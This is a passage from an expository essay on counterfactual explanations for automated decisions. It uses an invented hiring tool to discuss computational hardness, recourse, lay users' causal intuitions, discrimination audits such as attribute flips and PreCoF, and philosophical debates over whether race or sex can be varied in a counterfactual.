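Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different explanations. Their method produces these easily, because searches that start from different random points often end at different solutions. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, doubt that companies will disclose many of them. An applicant who hears all three explanations can work out much of the employer's points table, and companies like to keep their models secret. A company that discloses only some of the explanations chooses which ones.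 Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender deciding which interest rate the explanation should aim at. The lender could pick the rate that suits the borrower or the one that brings the most profit.

### Five families, and the difficulty of finding the best answer

Proximity and the other requirements select among explanations of one kind. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked what other kinds there could be. They defined nine axioms, or formal properties one might want in a method of explanation, and proved which of them a single method can satisfy together. For instance, no method can always return an answer, build it only from features the person already has, and also guarantee that any change to those features alters the decision. The possible combinations produce five families of explanation.

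A *necessary reason* is something present whose absence would change the decision. A *sufficient reason* is something whose presence would change it. Global reasons concern everyone who gets a certain decision, and local reasons concern one person. The table applies these definitions to the rejected applicant. It lists only the shortest reasons and allows only two values for experience, one year or three.

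| Family | What a reason consists of | For the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Values that every rejected record shares | None |
| Local necessary | The applicant's own values, any change to which alters the decision | No Python; no listed school |
| Global sufficient | Values that never occur together in a rejected record | Any two of Python, listed school and three years |
| Sceptical sufficient | The same, using only values the applicant lacks | Python together with a listed school |
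| Credulous sufficient | New values that alter the decision for this applicant | Python; a listed school |

Python alone belongs to the last family. It is enough for this applicant because the applicant also has three years of experience. Someone with Python, one year of experience and no listed school would still be rejected. Python and a listed school together are enough for any applicant. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues, give credulous sufficient reasons. So "Python would have got you an invitation" is a statement about one record, and an applicant who repeats it to a friend as a rule about the employer may mislead them.

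It can also be hard to find the smallest change. A tool with 50 yes-or-no inputs has more than a quadrillion possible records, too many to try one by one. If a tool adds points, as the invented one does, a computer can find the fewest changes needed by ranking the possible changes by the points they add and making the largest first until the score reaches the cutoff. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collected the known results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. Fast methods exist for such additive tools and for single decision trees. For common neural networks, most combinations of several models, and models that compare a person with the most similar past cases, finding the smallest change is generally NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

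Artelt and colleagues then proved that finding an approximate answer is also hard. For Wachter and colleagues' formula with yes-or-no inputs, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a total within any fixed multiple of the best one, or even within a multiple that grows exponentially with the size of the model. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer.

These are worst cases, and Artelt and colleagues accept that the usual rules of thumb often find useful explanations. But the results affect what a company can honestly tell people. It can check that Python would have changed the decision by running the tool once, but for a large model it may be impossible to check that no smaller change would have done so. Little work has been done on continuous inputs, such as income, and there are no hardness results yet for explanations that take account of causes in the world.

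### Is it only correlation?

Shmueli and colleagues call the relationship behind such explanations "correlation". In their systematic review, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) go further and conclude that the major algorithms provide "spurious correlations rather than cause/effects relationships".

The search can show that an input causes the tool's output to change, not just that the two are correlated. It takes one applicant's record, changes the Python entry, leaves every other entry alone and runs the tool again. If the output changes, the Python entry must be the reason, because nothing else was different. A correlation between Python and invitations could be spurious if applicants with Python also tended to have more experience and the tool rewarded only the experience. The search avoids this problem because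 it does not compare different applicants. It is an experiment, and a better controlled one than researchers can usually perform on people. Wachter and colleagues liken their approach to Judea Pearl's "mini-surgeries", which set a variable to a new value by force.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) defines counterfactual explanations in terms of a causal model. It distinguishes several senses in which an output can depend on an input, and notes that these are equivalent when the inputs are independent of each other. The fields on an application form are independent in the way this requires, because anyone testing the tool can fill in each one as they like.

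Chou and colleagues have a better case against methods such as LIME. LIME fits a simple model to a complicated model's outputs for records close to the one in question, then explains the simple model. The explanation can be wrong if the fit is poor. Anyone who derives a counterfactual explanation from such an approximation should run the altered record through the real tool before reporting it.

The tool did learn from correlations. Wachter and colleagues compare their explanations to statements about what someone believes. A person may trust a neighbour because the neighbour is a Capricorn, and would not have trusted them otherwise. The star sign causes the trust but has nothing to do with whether the neighbour deserves it. Similarly, the explanation does not show whether knowing Python leads to good work, how a person comes to learn it, or what else would change as they learned it.

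Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models of the world because accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They are right that one important use, correcting a mistaken record, doesn't require such a model. If the applicant already knows Python and the record is wrong, correcting the entry changes nothing else about the applicant, so the explanation correctly predicts the new decision. But learning Python may also change other things about an applicant that affect the decision, so the explanation's prediction may be wrong.

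### When the advice fails

*Recourse* means steps a person can take to obtain a better decision. Suppose the applicant leaves work for a year to learn Python, and the tool subtracts such gaps from a person's experience. The applicant follows the advice and applies again with Python and two counted years of experience. The new score is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, and the employer rejects the applicant again. The explanation was true, because it described a record with Python and three years of experience, but the applicant's efforts produced a record with Python and only two.

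According to Karimi and colleagues, the advice works whenever the inputs that a person changes have no influence on other inputs, because the person then ends up with exactly the record in the explanation. Otherwise the person generally ends up with a different record, which may or may not get the desired decision. They propose searching over actions instead of altered records, to find the action that requires the least effort and still leads to the desired decision when all its consequences are taken into account. To work out the consequences, they use Pearl's three steps, with the person's action in place of the change of group.

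For the applicant, such a search would compare whole plans. A year's course followed by another year of work gives 2 + 3 = 5 points after two years. Staying in the job for two years also gives 5 points, without any Python. An evening course would avoid a year away from work, but the distance formula counts only the inputs that change, so it leaves out the effort of keeping the job while studying.

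Ignoring the consequences of a change can also make advice too demanding. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a bank grants a loan if a person's salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. In an ordinary counterfactual explanation, the required salary might be $100,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to their savings, which is enough to qualify because 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

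Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on a German credit dataset. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated as risky, the older approach amounted to waiting six years. Their method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period. Across 50 rejected people, the older approach suggested actions that took on average 39% more effort, by the researchers' measure, with one type of model and 65% more with another. An advantage was expected, since they prove that their method can never do worse if the causal model is right. The percentages show how large the advantage can be, but they depend on causal equations that the researchers fitted to the data themselves, and on a measure that treats ageing and borrowing less as comparable efforts.

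The causal model also describes more precisely what people can change. Nobody can change their race, so a method should not suggest a different birthplace either, if birthplace influences race. People can change their bank balance directly, but their credit score changes only as a result of something else, such as paying off debts. A rule that sorts inputs only into "can change" and "cannot change" would misclassify the credit score.

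Karimi and colleagues concede that the true causal model is rarely known. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, later work proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full model, and offered a method that uses only the causal graph to find actions with a high probability of success. Relying on a graph raises the same disputes about graphs that arise in measuring discrimination. Leaving the graph out does not avoid them, because advice taken directly from an explanation rests on the assumption that the inputs do not influence each other, and facts about a person's life usually do.

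Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions that people make when they treat explanations as advice. The assumption that changing an input corresponds to an action fails for Python. In their example, a borrower is told that a higher income would have secured a loan. The borrower finds a better-paid job but is rejected again, because the model also counts time in the current job. The explanation had not mentioned that input, so the borrower had no reason to avoid changing jobs.

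People also assume that the data show which changes are equally large. One lender's data may equate a year in the job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, so the two lenders can explain the same refusal differently. Neither figure measures what a year or $5,000 means to the borrower. A third assumption is that the decision can be treated separately from the rest of a person's life, although someone who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job will not stay in the old one to please a lender. To account for such needs, the lender would have to know about the borrower's health, family and plans, which Barocas and colleagues regard as a disaster for privacy.

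The last assumption is that the model is stable, has only two possible outcomes, and is built so that every step in the recommended direction helps the applicant. Real models can break all three conditions. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone who stays too long loses the benefit. Models also change while people are acting on the advice. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues have proposed treating an explanation as a promise that the company must keep. Such a promise would protect the applicant if the employer raised the cutoff, but not if taking the year-long course reduced the applicant's experience, because the applicant's record would no longer match the one in the promise.

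### What lay readers make of it

People who receive an explanation may not notice that it concerns only the model. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested this with 93 people in the UK and Ireland. Participants imagined that a friend, Tom, wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, such as having an advanced degree, owning an office plant or renting a penthouse. A control group of 30 heard nothing about AI. A second group of 31 learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group of 32 also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

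Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, whether they would expect people with the factor to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary. The first rating measures belief in a correlation, and the second measures belief in a cause. Those who had read explanations gave higher recommendation ratings than either of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. But the explanation group's ratings of expected earnings did not differ significantly from those of the group that had seen only the prediction. The explanations had apparently strengthened people's belief that acquiring a factor would raise pay, without changing how well they thought the factor predicted pay. There was no significant effect for degrees and employment sector, perhaps because participants already thought that these raise salaries.

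A second experiment, with 271 people, replicated the finding and tested a remedy. Half of the participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the factors need not cause higher salaries. Among those who received explanations, the note lowered the recommendation ratings, which then did not differ significantly from the ratings of people who had seen only the prediction.

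The effect in the first experiment was small, and Tešić and Hahn had made up the explanations, each with a single factor that always pointed towards higher pay. The setting also differs from hiring, because the system only predicted Tom's salary and had no part in setting it. Knowing about an office plant could therefore improve the prediction even if the plant had no effect on his pay. The invented employer acts on the tool's output, so an applicant who gains Python and keeps the three years of experience will get the invitation. The applicant would be wrong to conclude from this that Python makes people better at the job. An employer can make the same mistake by reading a tool's explanations as evidence that its criteria are sound.

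## What an explanation can and cannot show about discrimination

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations partly to give people grounds for contesting decisions. For an applicant who suspects discrimination, an explanation that names the protected attribute can prove something definite about the tool, but one that omits it shows nothing about the attribute's role. Neither kind shows how much difference the attribute makes overall.

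### When changing only the group changes the result

An *attribute flip* reruns a tool with only the entry for a person's group changed. If the tool rejects an applicant but invites the same applicant after the flip, its output for that person depends directly on the group entry, because everything else is the same in both runs.

The flip gives the applicant a counterfactual explanation, and it also answers a causal question. Write f(a, x) for the tool's output, where a is the group entry and x stands for all the other inputs. The flip measures

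f(1, x) − f(0, x)

for one person's x. Among the quantities that causal researchers estimate, Shmueli and colleagues list a close relative, the average controlled direct effect,

E[Y(1, t₂) − Y(0, t₂)],

in which the researcher holds a second variable at the value t₂. A flip yields the difference inside the brackets for a single applicant, with the other inputs held at that applicant's own values.

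The contrast Shmueli and colleagues draw between samples and individuals therefore does not hold for a tool that always returns the same output for the same input. Averages are still needed for a language model that might score the same résumé 70 on one run and 74 on the next.

Many explanations change several inputs at once, like the one for the defendant who would have been low-risk if over 30 and Caucasian. The change of age alone might have been enough, in which case race played no part. Testing each change separately would settle this. A search that keeps the distance from the original record short will usually leave out a change that doesn't affect the result, because every change adds to the distance. Wachter and colleagues can therefore conclude, for the distance measures they use, that if an explanation changes a person's race, the treatment of that person depends on race.

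Testing attributes one at a time can also miss discrimination based on a combination of them. For example, a tool might reject a black woman, still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, and accept her if both were changed. *PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023) therefore allows explanations that combine protected attributes.

A score can depend directly on group membership even if membership makes no difference overall. In a modified version of the invented case, nobody in group 1 attended a listed school, and the employer makes up for this by adding 2 points for everyone in group 1. A group 0 applicant with a listed school, one year of experience and no Python scores 3 and is rejected. Changing only the group entry would raise the score to 5. But if this applicant had belonged to group 1 all along, they would have gained the bonus and missed the listed school,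 so the score would still have been 3.

| Share invited | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| With their actual records | 75% | 75% |
| With only the group entry changed | 100% | 25% |
| Had they belonged to the other group | 75% | 75% |

Flipping the group input changes the result for a quarter of group 0 and half of group 1, yet group membership has zero total effect on any applicant's result, and the tool satisfies counterfactual fairness. If a rejected applicant from group 0 is told "you would have been invited if you had belonged to group 1", the explanation is true of the flip. But the applicant would be wrong to infer that they would have been invited had they lived as a member of group 1.

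### When no explanation mentions the group

After their remark about race, Wachter and colleagues warn that "the converse statement is *not* true". An explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because each explanation describes only some of the inputs the decision depends on.

Their explanations for five of the law students show this. For the two black students, the explanations changed both the entrance test score and race. One of them would have needed to be white and to have scored 33.5 instead of 28 to get an average prediction. For the three white students, the explanations changed only the test score. The same network made all five predictions, and it used race, but a white student who read only their own explanation could not have learned that from it.

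In that example, the explanation omitted the attribute because the search had found a smaller change that reached the target. An auditor can check for this by flipping the attribute directly. In the original invented case, no explanation can mention group because the tool has no input for it. The auditor therefore has nothing to flip, even though group membership has a total effect of 25 percentage points through the listed schools.

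Inferences in the opposite direction, from effects to explanations, are limited too.

| If this is known | It follows that | It does not follow that |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only the group entry changes one person's result | The tool uses the entry for that person | Membership has a total effect |
| An explanation leaves the group out | Nothing about the group | The tool ignores the group |
| Changing only the group entry makes no difference on any possible record | No minimal explanation will name the group | Membership has no total effect |
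| The average total effect is zero | Any effects of membership cancel out | The tool ignores the group |
| The average total effect is not zero | Membership affects decisions by some route | An explanation will name the group |

Wachter and colleagues themselves doubt that explanations of individual decisions are the right tool for finding systematic bias, and expect large-scale statistics to work better. However, one can also produce statistics by collecting many explanations and counting them.

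### Counting explanations in two groups

Goethals and colleagues count how often a change to one input would have reversed a rejection, and compare the frequencies in two groups. For an input j and a group g, they define

CoF(j, g) = (rejected members of g whom a change to j alone would get accepted) / (all rejected members of g)

PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, other group).

PreCoF stands for Predictive Counterfactual Fairness. The name is unfortunate because the measure is not a version of counterfactual fairness and needs no causal graph. The method tries the values that divide the data into tenths for numerical inputs and up to ten common values for categorical inputs.

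In the original invented case, only one kind of applicant from group 0 is rejected, compared with four equally common kinds from group 1. The last three columns show whether each change alone would get the applicant an invitation. A dash means that the applicant already has that value.

| Rejected applicant | Score | Python | Listed school | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0: listed school, no Python, one year | 3 | Yes | – | Yes |
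| Group 1: listed school, no Python, one year | 3 | Yes | – | Yes |
| Group 1: no listed school, Python, one year | 3 | – | Yes | Yes |
| Group 1: no listed school, no Python, three years | 3 | Yes | Yes | – |
| Group 1: no listed school, no Python, one year | 1 | No | No | No |
| PreCoF, in percentage points | | 50 − 100 = −50 | 50 − 0 = +50 | 50 − 100 = −50 |

The school stands out at +50, so the method finds the proxy even though the tool has no input for group. The employer rejects half of group 1, and half of those rejected would have been invited with a listed school. That makes 25% of the group, which matches the total effect. But the two agree only if group membership causes the difference in schooling. If a hidden factor such as region accounted for all of that difference, the total effect would be zero and PreCoF would still be +50. Goethals and colleagues say that their measure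 describes the model and not the data behind it.

This focus on the model is sometimes an advantage over ordinary statistics. Goethals and colleagues give a toy example with ten pupils and a model that fails anyone who attends School 2 or has a low IQ. The model passes 40% of the boys and 20% of the girls. Because the boys and girls have different hobbies, a common statistical adjustment attributes the whole gap to hobbies, even though the model does not use them. PreCoF is zero for hobbies and +67 points for the school.

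Goethals and colleagues trained one type of model, a random forest, on five public datasets. They first included the protected attribute and looked for what they call explicit bias, where changing that attribute alone would have changed a person's prediction. Then they removed the attribute, retrained the model, and calculated PreCoF for the remaining inputs to find implicit bias. Finally, they also removed the input with the highest PreCoF. The gap in the table is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions.

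| Data and favourable prediction | Explanations that change only the protected attribute | Input with the highest PreCoF | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it | Gap without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income: high income | 13 "if you had been a man", 1 reverse | Marital status | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| Catalonia, young offenders: no new offence | 7 of 28 foreigners "if you had been a local", 0 reverse | National group | 0.175 | 0.119 | 0.010 |
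| US communities: not violent | None | Share of children born to unmarried parents | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Portuguese pupils: above-average grade | 3 "if you had been a girl", 0 reverse | School | 0.043 | 0.115 | 0.066 |
| US law students: passing the bar exam | 45 "if you had been white", 3 reverse | Entrance test | 0.159 | 0.143 | 0.075 |

The Catalan result is the clearest success. A quarter of the foreigners predicted to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction as locals. When Goethals and colleagues removed foreign status from the model, national group replaced much of its effect. Removing that too almost closed the gap, while accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 70.8%. The gap after the first removal is uncertain, because it is printed as 0.119 but the two rates beside it, 81.2% and 75.2%, differ by only 0.060. At least one of these numbers must be wrong. Twenty-eight foreigners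 is also a small number, and Goethals and colleagues caution that the patterns are trustworthy only when both groups in the test data are large enough.

In the income data, the flip showed that the model depended directly on sex, but only 14 people received an explanation that showed this, and removing sex did not change the gap. Removing marital status had little more effect. The model probably still had much of the same information, because another input recorded whether someone was a husband.

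The pupils' data resemble the case of the group bonus. Girls had better average grades than boys, 12.25 against 11.41, and the model that included sex gave them some credit for this. That is why three boys would have done better as girls. But more girls attended the school with lower average grades, and the model penalized them for that. Removing sex from the model removed the credit but not the penalty, so the girls' disadvantage grew from 0.043 to 0.115. An auditor who only tested the effect of changing each pupil's sex would have concluded that the model was biased against boys.

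Among the law students, the flip had an effect in one direction for 45 students and in the opposite direction for 3. Averaging these individual effects would have subtracted one group's effects from the other's.

### Distance from the cutoff

The two values of −50 in the invented case are easy to misread. The tool gives everyone the same 2 points for Python, so it is no harsher on group 0 in this respect. Python and experience appear more often in group 0's explanations because every rejected applicant in that group is one change away from an invitation. In group 1, a quarter of the rejected applicants need two changes, so they have no single-input explanation.

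In data on COMPAS, Goethals and colleagues found that every input appeared more often in the explanations of defendants who were not African-American. Among defendants with an unfavourable prediction, those who were not African-American were on average closer to the cutoff, so changing one input was more often enough to make the prediction favourable. Without this fact, the result would suggest that no input counted especially against African-American defendants, even though they were on average further from a favourable prediction.

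A measure called *burden* avoids this mistake. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Unfairness*, define it as the average distance between the members of a group and their counterfactuals:

Burden(G) = (1/|G|) Σ distance(x_i, x′_i).

If each altered input counts as 1, the burden on rejected applicants is 1 in group 0 and (1 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.25 in group 1. Burden correctly shows that group 1 is worse off, but it does not identify the school as the reason, and it depends on the choice of distance. An auditor would want both figures.

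The cutoff also affects which inputs PreCoF reports. Goethals and colleagues took data on bank customers, assigned each customer a sex at random, and added an input related to both sex and the outcome. A small decision tree trained on these data used the added input heavily in its scores, but at a cutoff of 0.5 the input never changed a decision, and PreCoF did not report it. At a cutoff of 0.7 or 0.8, it had the highest PreCoF of any input. An employer who raises the cutoff after a clean audit may therefore need to repeat the audit.

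### Filters that hide bias

Good advice should be actionable and plausible, but both requirements can remove evidence that an auditor needs. Actionable advice, for example, leaves out race, sex and the listed school because an applicant can't change them. If the PreCoF count in the invented case included only actionable changes, it would omit the school and leave Python and experience at −50 each. The audit would then seem to show that only group 0 had grounds for complaint.

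Requiring explanations to be plausible can hide discrimination. Goethals and colleagues imagine hiring data in which all the men are tall and all the women are short. If a model rejects short people, the explanation "you would have been hired if you had been taller" would expose this. But a plausibility filter removes that explanation for every woman, because the data contain no tall women. *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, by Goethals, Martens and Calders, gives the similar example of "change your native language to English". The filter hides an input's role more often when the input separates the groups more completely.

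Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, object that changing a person's race but keeping their postcode may produce a combination that is rare in the population. They instead compare each person with a real member of the other group who has the same recorded outcome and similar values on the inputs that should count, such as income and credit history. They do not match on proxies such as postcodes. They also compare the reasons for the two predictions, because a lender could approve one applicant for income and a similar one for collateral, and comparing only the approvals would not reveal the difference.

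The rejected applicant has no Python and three years of experience. Matching on Python and experience would pair this applicant with someone from group 0 who has the same qualifications but attended a listed school, scored 5 points and was invited. This comparison reveals a difference in outcome that the flip cannot, but only because the auditor has decided that the school should not count. Popoola and Sheppard rightly do not present their matched pairs as true causal counterfactuals, since two people with equal incomes may differ in other ways.

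An implausible record is a poor guide to what would have happened to a real person in another group. It is still a good input for testing what the tool does with an entry, so an auditor asking about the tool has no reason to filter it out.

### Explanations chosen or shaped by the developer

A developer can hide a proxy without saying anything false. The employer in the invented case could give every rejected applicant a true and minimal explanation that never mentions schools. It would tell applicants who need one change that they needed Python, or two more years of experience if they already had Python. It would tell applicants with 1 point that they needed both.

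Goethals and colleagues designed PreCoF partly to stop developers from influencing the result through their choice of distance measure or search order. PreCoF prevents this by trying every input instead of stopping at the first explanation. When they repeated their analysis with an existing search method, they found broadly the same patterns, but PreCoF was better at catching all the cases of explicit bias. Its limitation is that it tries only one input at a time. They also want independent auditors to run such tests, because a model's owner has an interest in the result.

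Thorough searching does not help if the developer has built the model to mislead the search. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that a developer can mislead several common search methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues. The demonstration used neural networks and assumed that the developer knew which method the auditor would use. Auditors could keep their method secret, but the paper leaves open whether a model trained to mislead one method might also mislead another.

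Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, draw the much more general conclusion that methods that explain a model after the fact, using only its inputs and outputs, are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". They define procedural fairness as giving people who are alike in every relevant respect the same kinds of explanation, whichever group they belong to. In their proof sketch, they imagine a model that behaves fairly on all the records an auditor tries but unfairly on the people it later assesses. The auditor would get the same explanations for this model as for one that is always fair.

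The argument is sound for a tool with more possible records than anyone can try, but "structurally incapable" overstates it. The invented tool with an added group entry would have only 16 possible records, if experience is either one or three years, and an auditor who ran all of them would see how the tool treats every one. With a larger tool, the auditor can rerun real applications from the employer's files, which makes it harder for the tool to treat test records differently. This is still possible, because flipped versions of those applications may contain rare combinations that a model could recognise. Treating test records differently would also defeat other tests that feed records to a closed model, so the problem is hardly specific to explanations.

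The argument is also about certifying that a tool doesn't discriminate, not about detecting discrimination. If flipping an attribute changes one applicant's result, the tool used that attribute in that case, however it behaves elsewhere. Popoola and Sheppard say that an audit gives "a lower bound on procedural fairness". "A lower bound on *un*fairness" would be clearer, since there is at least as much unfairness as the audit found.

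### Using explanations to expose a proxy

An auditor can't detect a proxy just by changing an input and checking whether the decision changes, because the auditor also has to link a seemingly neutral input to a group. Several methods do this by combining explanations with outside information about who belongs to which group.

Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, train a second model to guess the protected attribute from the other inputs. In their example, a bank's system refuses a loan to Anna, a young researcher. Their method alters her contract, income and transactions until the system approves the loan, and then gives both profiles to the second model. If it classifies the original profile as female and the approved one as male, the changes that win approval also make a person look like a man. For each rejected person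 they calculate

CFlips = (approved profiles classified in the other group) / (all approved profiles generated),

and compare the averages for the two groups. In the invented case, the applicant has two single-input explanations. Adding Python leaves a profile that must belong to group 1, while adding a listed school produces one that more probably belongs to group 0, so CFlips is one half. Cornacchia and colleagues write that Anna's result "demonstrates decision bias", which is too strong. If men in the data have higher incomes, any lender who considers income will produce some flips. Elsewhere they call a flip a warning sign, and that is a fairer description.

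Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use *abductive explanations*, each of which is a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, whatever the rest of the record contains. For the rejected applicant, the explanation is having neither Python nor a listed school. If nobody has more than three years of experience, nobody who lacks both can score more than 3.

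An abductive explanation is a set of facts that guarantees a decision. If the set guarantees a rejection without including the person's group, changing only the group cannot reverse the rejection. Sonna and Grastien adopt an existing theorem that changing only the protected attribute alters a decision exactly when *every* abductive explanation of the decision includes that attribute.

They then look for explanations that omit the attribute but fit only one group in practice. The applicant's explanation is one of these, because everyone in group 0 has a listed school. A decision is biased in their extended sense if each of its explanations either names the attribute or fits only one group. In the invented case, this definition covers exactly the rejected applicants who would have been invited with a listed school. It excludes the applicant with 1 point, who would have been rejected even with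 a listed school.

Sonna and Grastien also prove that the flip test can give opposite verdicts on two tools that make the same decision about every real person. Suppose again that nobody in group 1 attended a listed school. One employer gives 2 points for a listed school, and another gives 2 points for belonging to group 0. Both employers invite the same people, but only the tool that uses the group entry fails the flip test. An employer who knew this could pass the test by replacing the group entry with the school.

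The extended definition closes this loophole, but it works only if the rules have no exceptions. If even one applicant from group 0 had neither a listed school nor Python, the rejected applicant's explanation would fit both groups, and the method would find no discrimination. A rule learned from data may also hold only in that data. In an example based on German credit records, a man called Yahya gets a good rating, and the explanation includes being single and wanting a loan for a car. Sonna and Grastien count this as proxy discrimination because the records contain no single woman who wanted a car loan, though such women certainly exist outside the records.

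*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a method in which the auditor, instead of relying on learned rules, lists which inputs are qualifications and which are protected attributes or their proxies. The method sets the protected attributes and proxies to the advantaged group's values, runs the tool again, and flags the decision if it changes. Barach tested this on the Adult and COMPAS data, not on real hiring decisions. When the method ranked the Adult decisions by how far the score moved, a decision that changed ranked above one that did not in about 96% of comparisons, against 67% for a ranking by group membership. But Barach defines a biased decision as one that changes in the second run, and takes the ranking from the same two runs. The 96% therefore measures how well the size of the score shift predicts a changed decision, not how well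 the method finds independently established discrimination.

The ranking could still save work. If staff reviewed only the top 5% of decisions, they would see 55% of the people denied a favourable result because of the protected inputs, compared with 6% if they chose cases by group. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it, and Barach attributes the remainder to qualifications that are correlated with the protected attributes. The method also misses any proxy that is not on the proxy list. For the rejected applicant, the result depends on how the auditor has classified the school. If the school is classified as a proxy, the second run changes it to a listed school, the score rises from 3 to 5, and the method flags the rejection. The school and the score stay the same if it is classified as a qualification.

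## Whether race or sex can be changed in a counterfactual

Barach's audit, the attribute flip and counterfactual fairness all compare a person with a version of the same person who belongs to another group. Critics from philosophy, law and sociology doubt that this comparison makes sense when the group is a race or a sex. If they are right, the causal question may have no answer, and an explanation such as "you would have got the interview if you had been white" may not make sense either.

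### The objection

Paul Holland argued in 1986 that a causal effect is the difference between what happens to a unit under two treatments, so the unit must be able to receive either one. He and Rubin summarized this view as "No causation without manipulation". Someone with a headache, for example, could have taken aspirin or water. Race, however, is an attribute, and Holland argued that a unit whose attribute changed would "no longer be the same unit" (quoted in Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, 2019). He concluded that claims about attributes as causes only describe associations in a population.

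Kohler-Hausmann thinks this premise misidentifies the difficulty. If the only problem were that nobody can change a person's race, an experimenter could change what other people see, as the comedian Eddie Murphy did in a 1984 television sketch when he put on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Kohler-Hausmann instead starts from the constructivist view that slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law, rather than genes, produced the racial categories of the United States. On this view, a person's race is a position in a set of social relations, and skin colour and names are signs of that position, so an experimenter who changes a sign and reports "the effect of race" has confused the sign with the category.

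Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, turn this into an objection to causal graphs. Such graphs rely on *modularity*, the assumption that one can alter any causal link in the model without changing the others. Direct effects depend on this assumption. For example, to find the direct effect of sex on admission at Berkeley, an analyst imagines that everyone applies to the mathematics department and then varies the sex on the application form.

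Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that some of the arrows in these graphs do not stand for causes. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but hydrogen and oxygen make up, or *constitute*, water rather than causing it. Similarly, the authority of the pope is part of what Catholicism is. A particular Catholic may reject papal infallibility, but if the whole religion gave it up, "Catholic" would mean something else and might have other consequences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that part of what sex means in our society is likewise that more men than women apply to mathematics departments, so an analyst can't remove this pattern and assume that sex would otherwise work as before.

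They also argue that a separable trait would be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This may be unfair, but it is not the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the category would gain social meaning, and there would be a reason to protect it. An analyst who strips sex of its social meaning therefore leaves out what makes sex discrimination a distinct kind of wrong.

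The example shows that a physical trait alone cannot explain why sex discrimination is a special wrong. An experiment that varies a sign of sex could still measure something, since employers may respond to the sign because of what it means to them.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, extend the objection to explainable AI. In their example, a bank refuses Nora a loan, and the explanation is that she would have got it if she had not been Latina. They ask which theory of race could make sense of this counterfactual. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If races are social constructions, Kasirzadeh and Smart argue, the concept serves the fight against injustice, and one cannot vary a person's race apart from that purpose. They reject the remaining theory, that race is a biological trait,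 as scientifically outdated.

The argument about constructivism is too quick, because someone can value a concept for its use against injustice and still ask what would have happened to Nora in a different social position. Kasirzadeh and Smart's other question, about what to hold constant, is harder to answer. The philosophers' test is to consider the worlds most similar to ours in which Nora is not Latina. It is unclear whether she keeps her income and address in those worlds or has the ones she would probably have had if she were not Latina. The explanation may be true on one choice and false on the other. Pearl answers that people share a mental model of how the world works and use it to decide what to hold constant. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that people in different social positions share one.

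Counterfactual fairness has been described as changing a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same, but its definition recomputes whatever depends on race. An analyst therefore has to know which characteristics depend on race and which are part of race itself.

### Replies

Judea Pearl denies that a cause must be something people can actually manipulate. Smoking causes cancer even though no ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, and we can describe what such an experiment would look like. This answers Holland's premise if the obstacle to manipulation is practical. Pearl gave a similar answer to critics who described machines whose mechanisms cannot be altered separately, saying that the analyst only has to suppose that one part stops. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that removing part of a social category may turn it into something else. A water molecule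 that loses a hydrogen atom becomes a hydroxide ion, and we cannot predict how the ion will behave from what we know about water.

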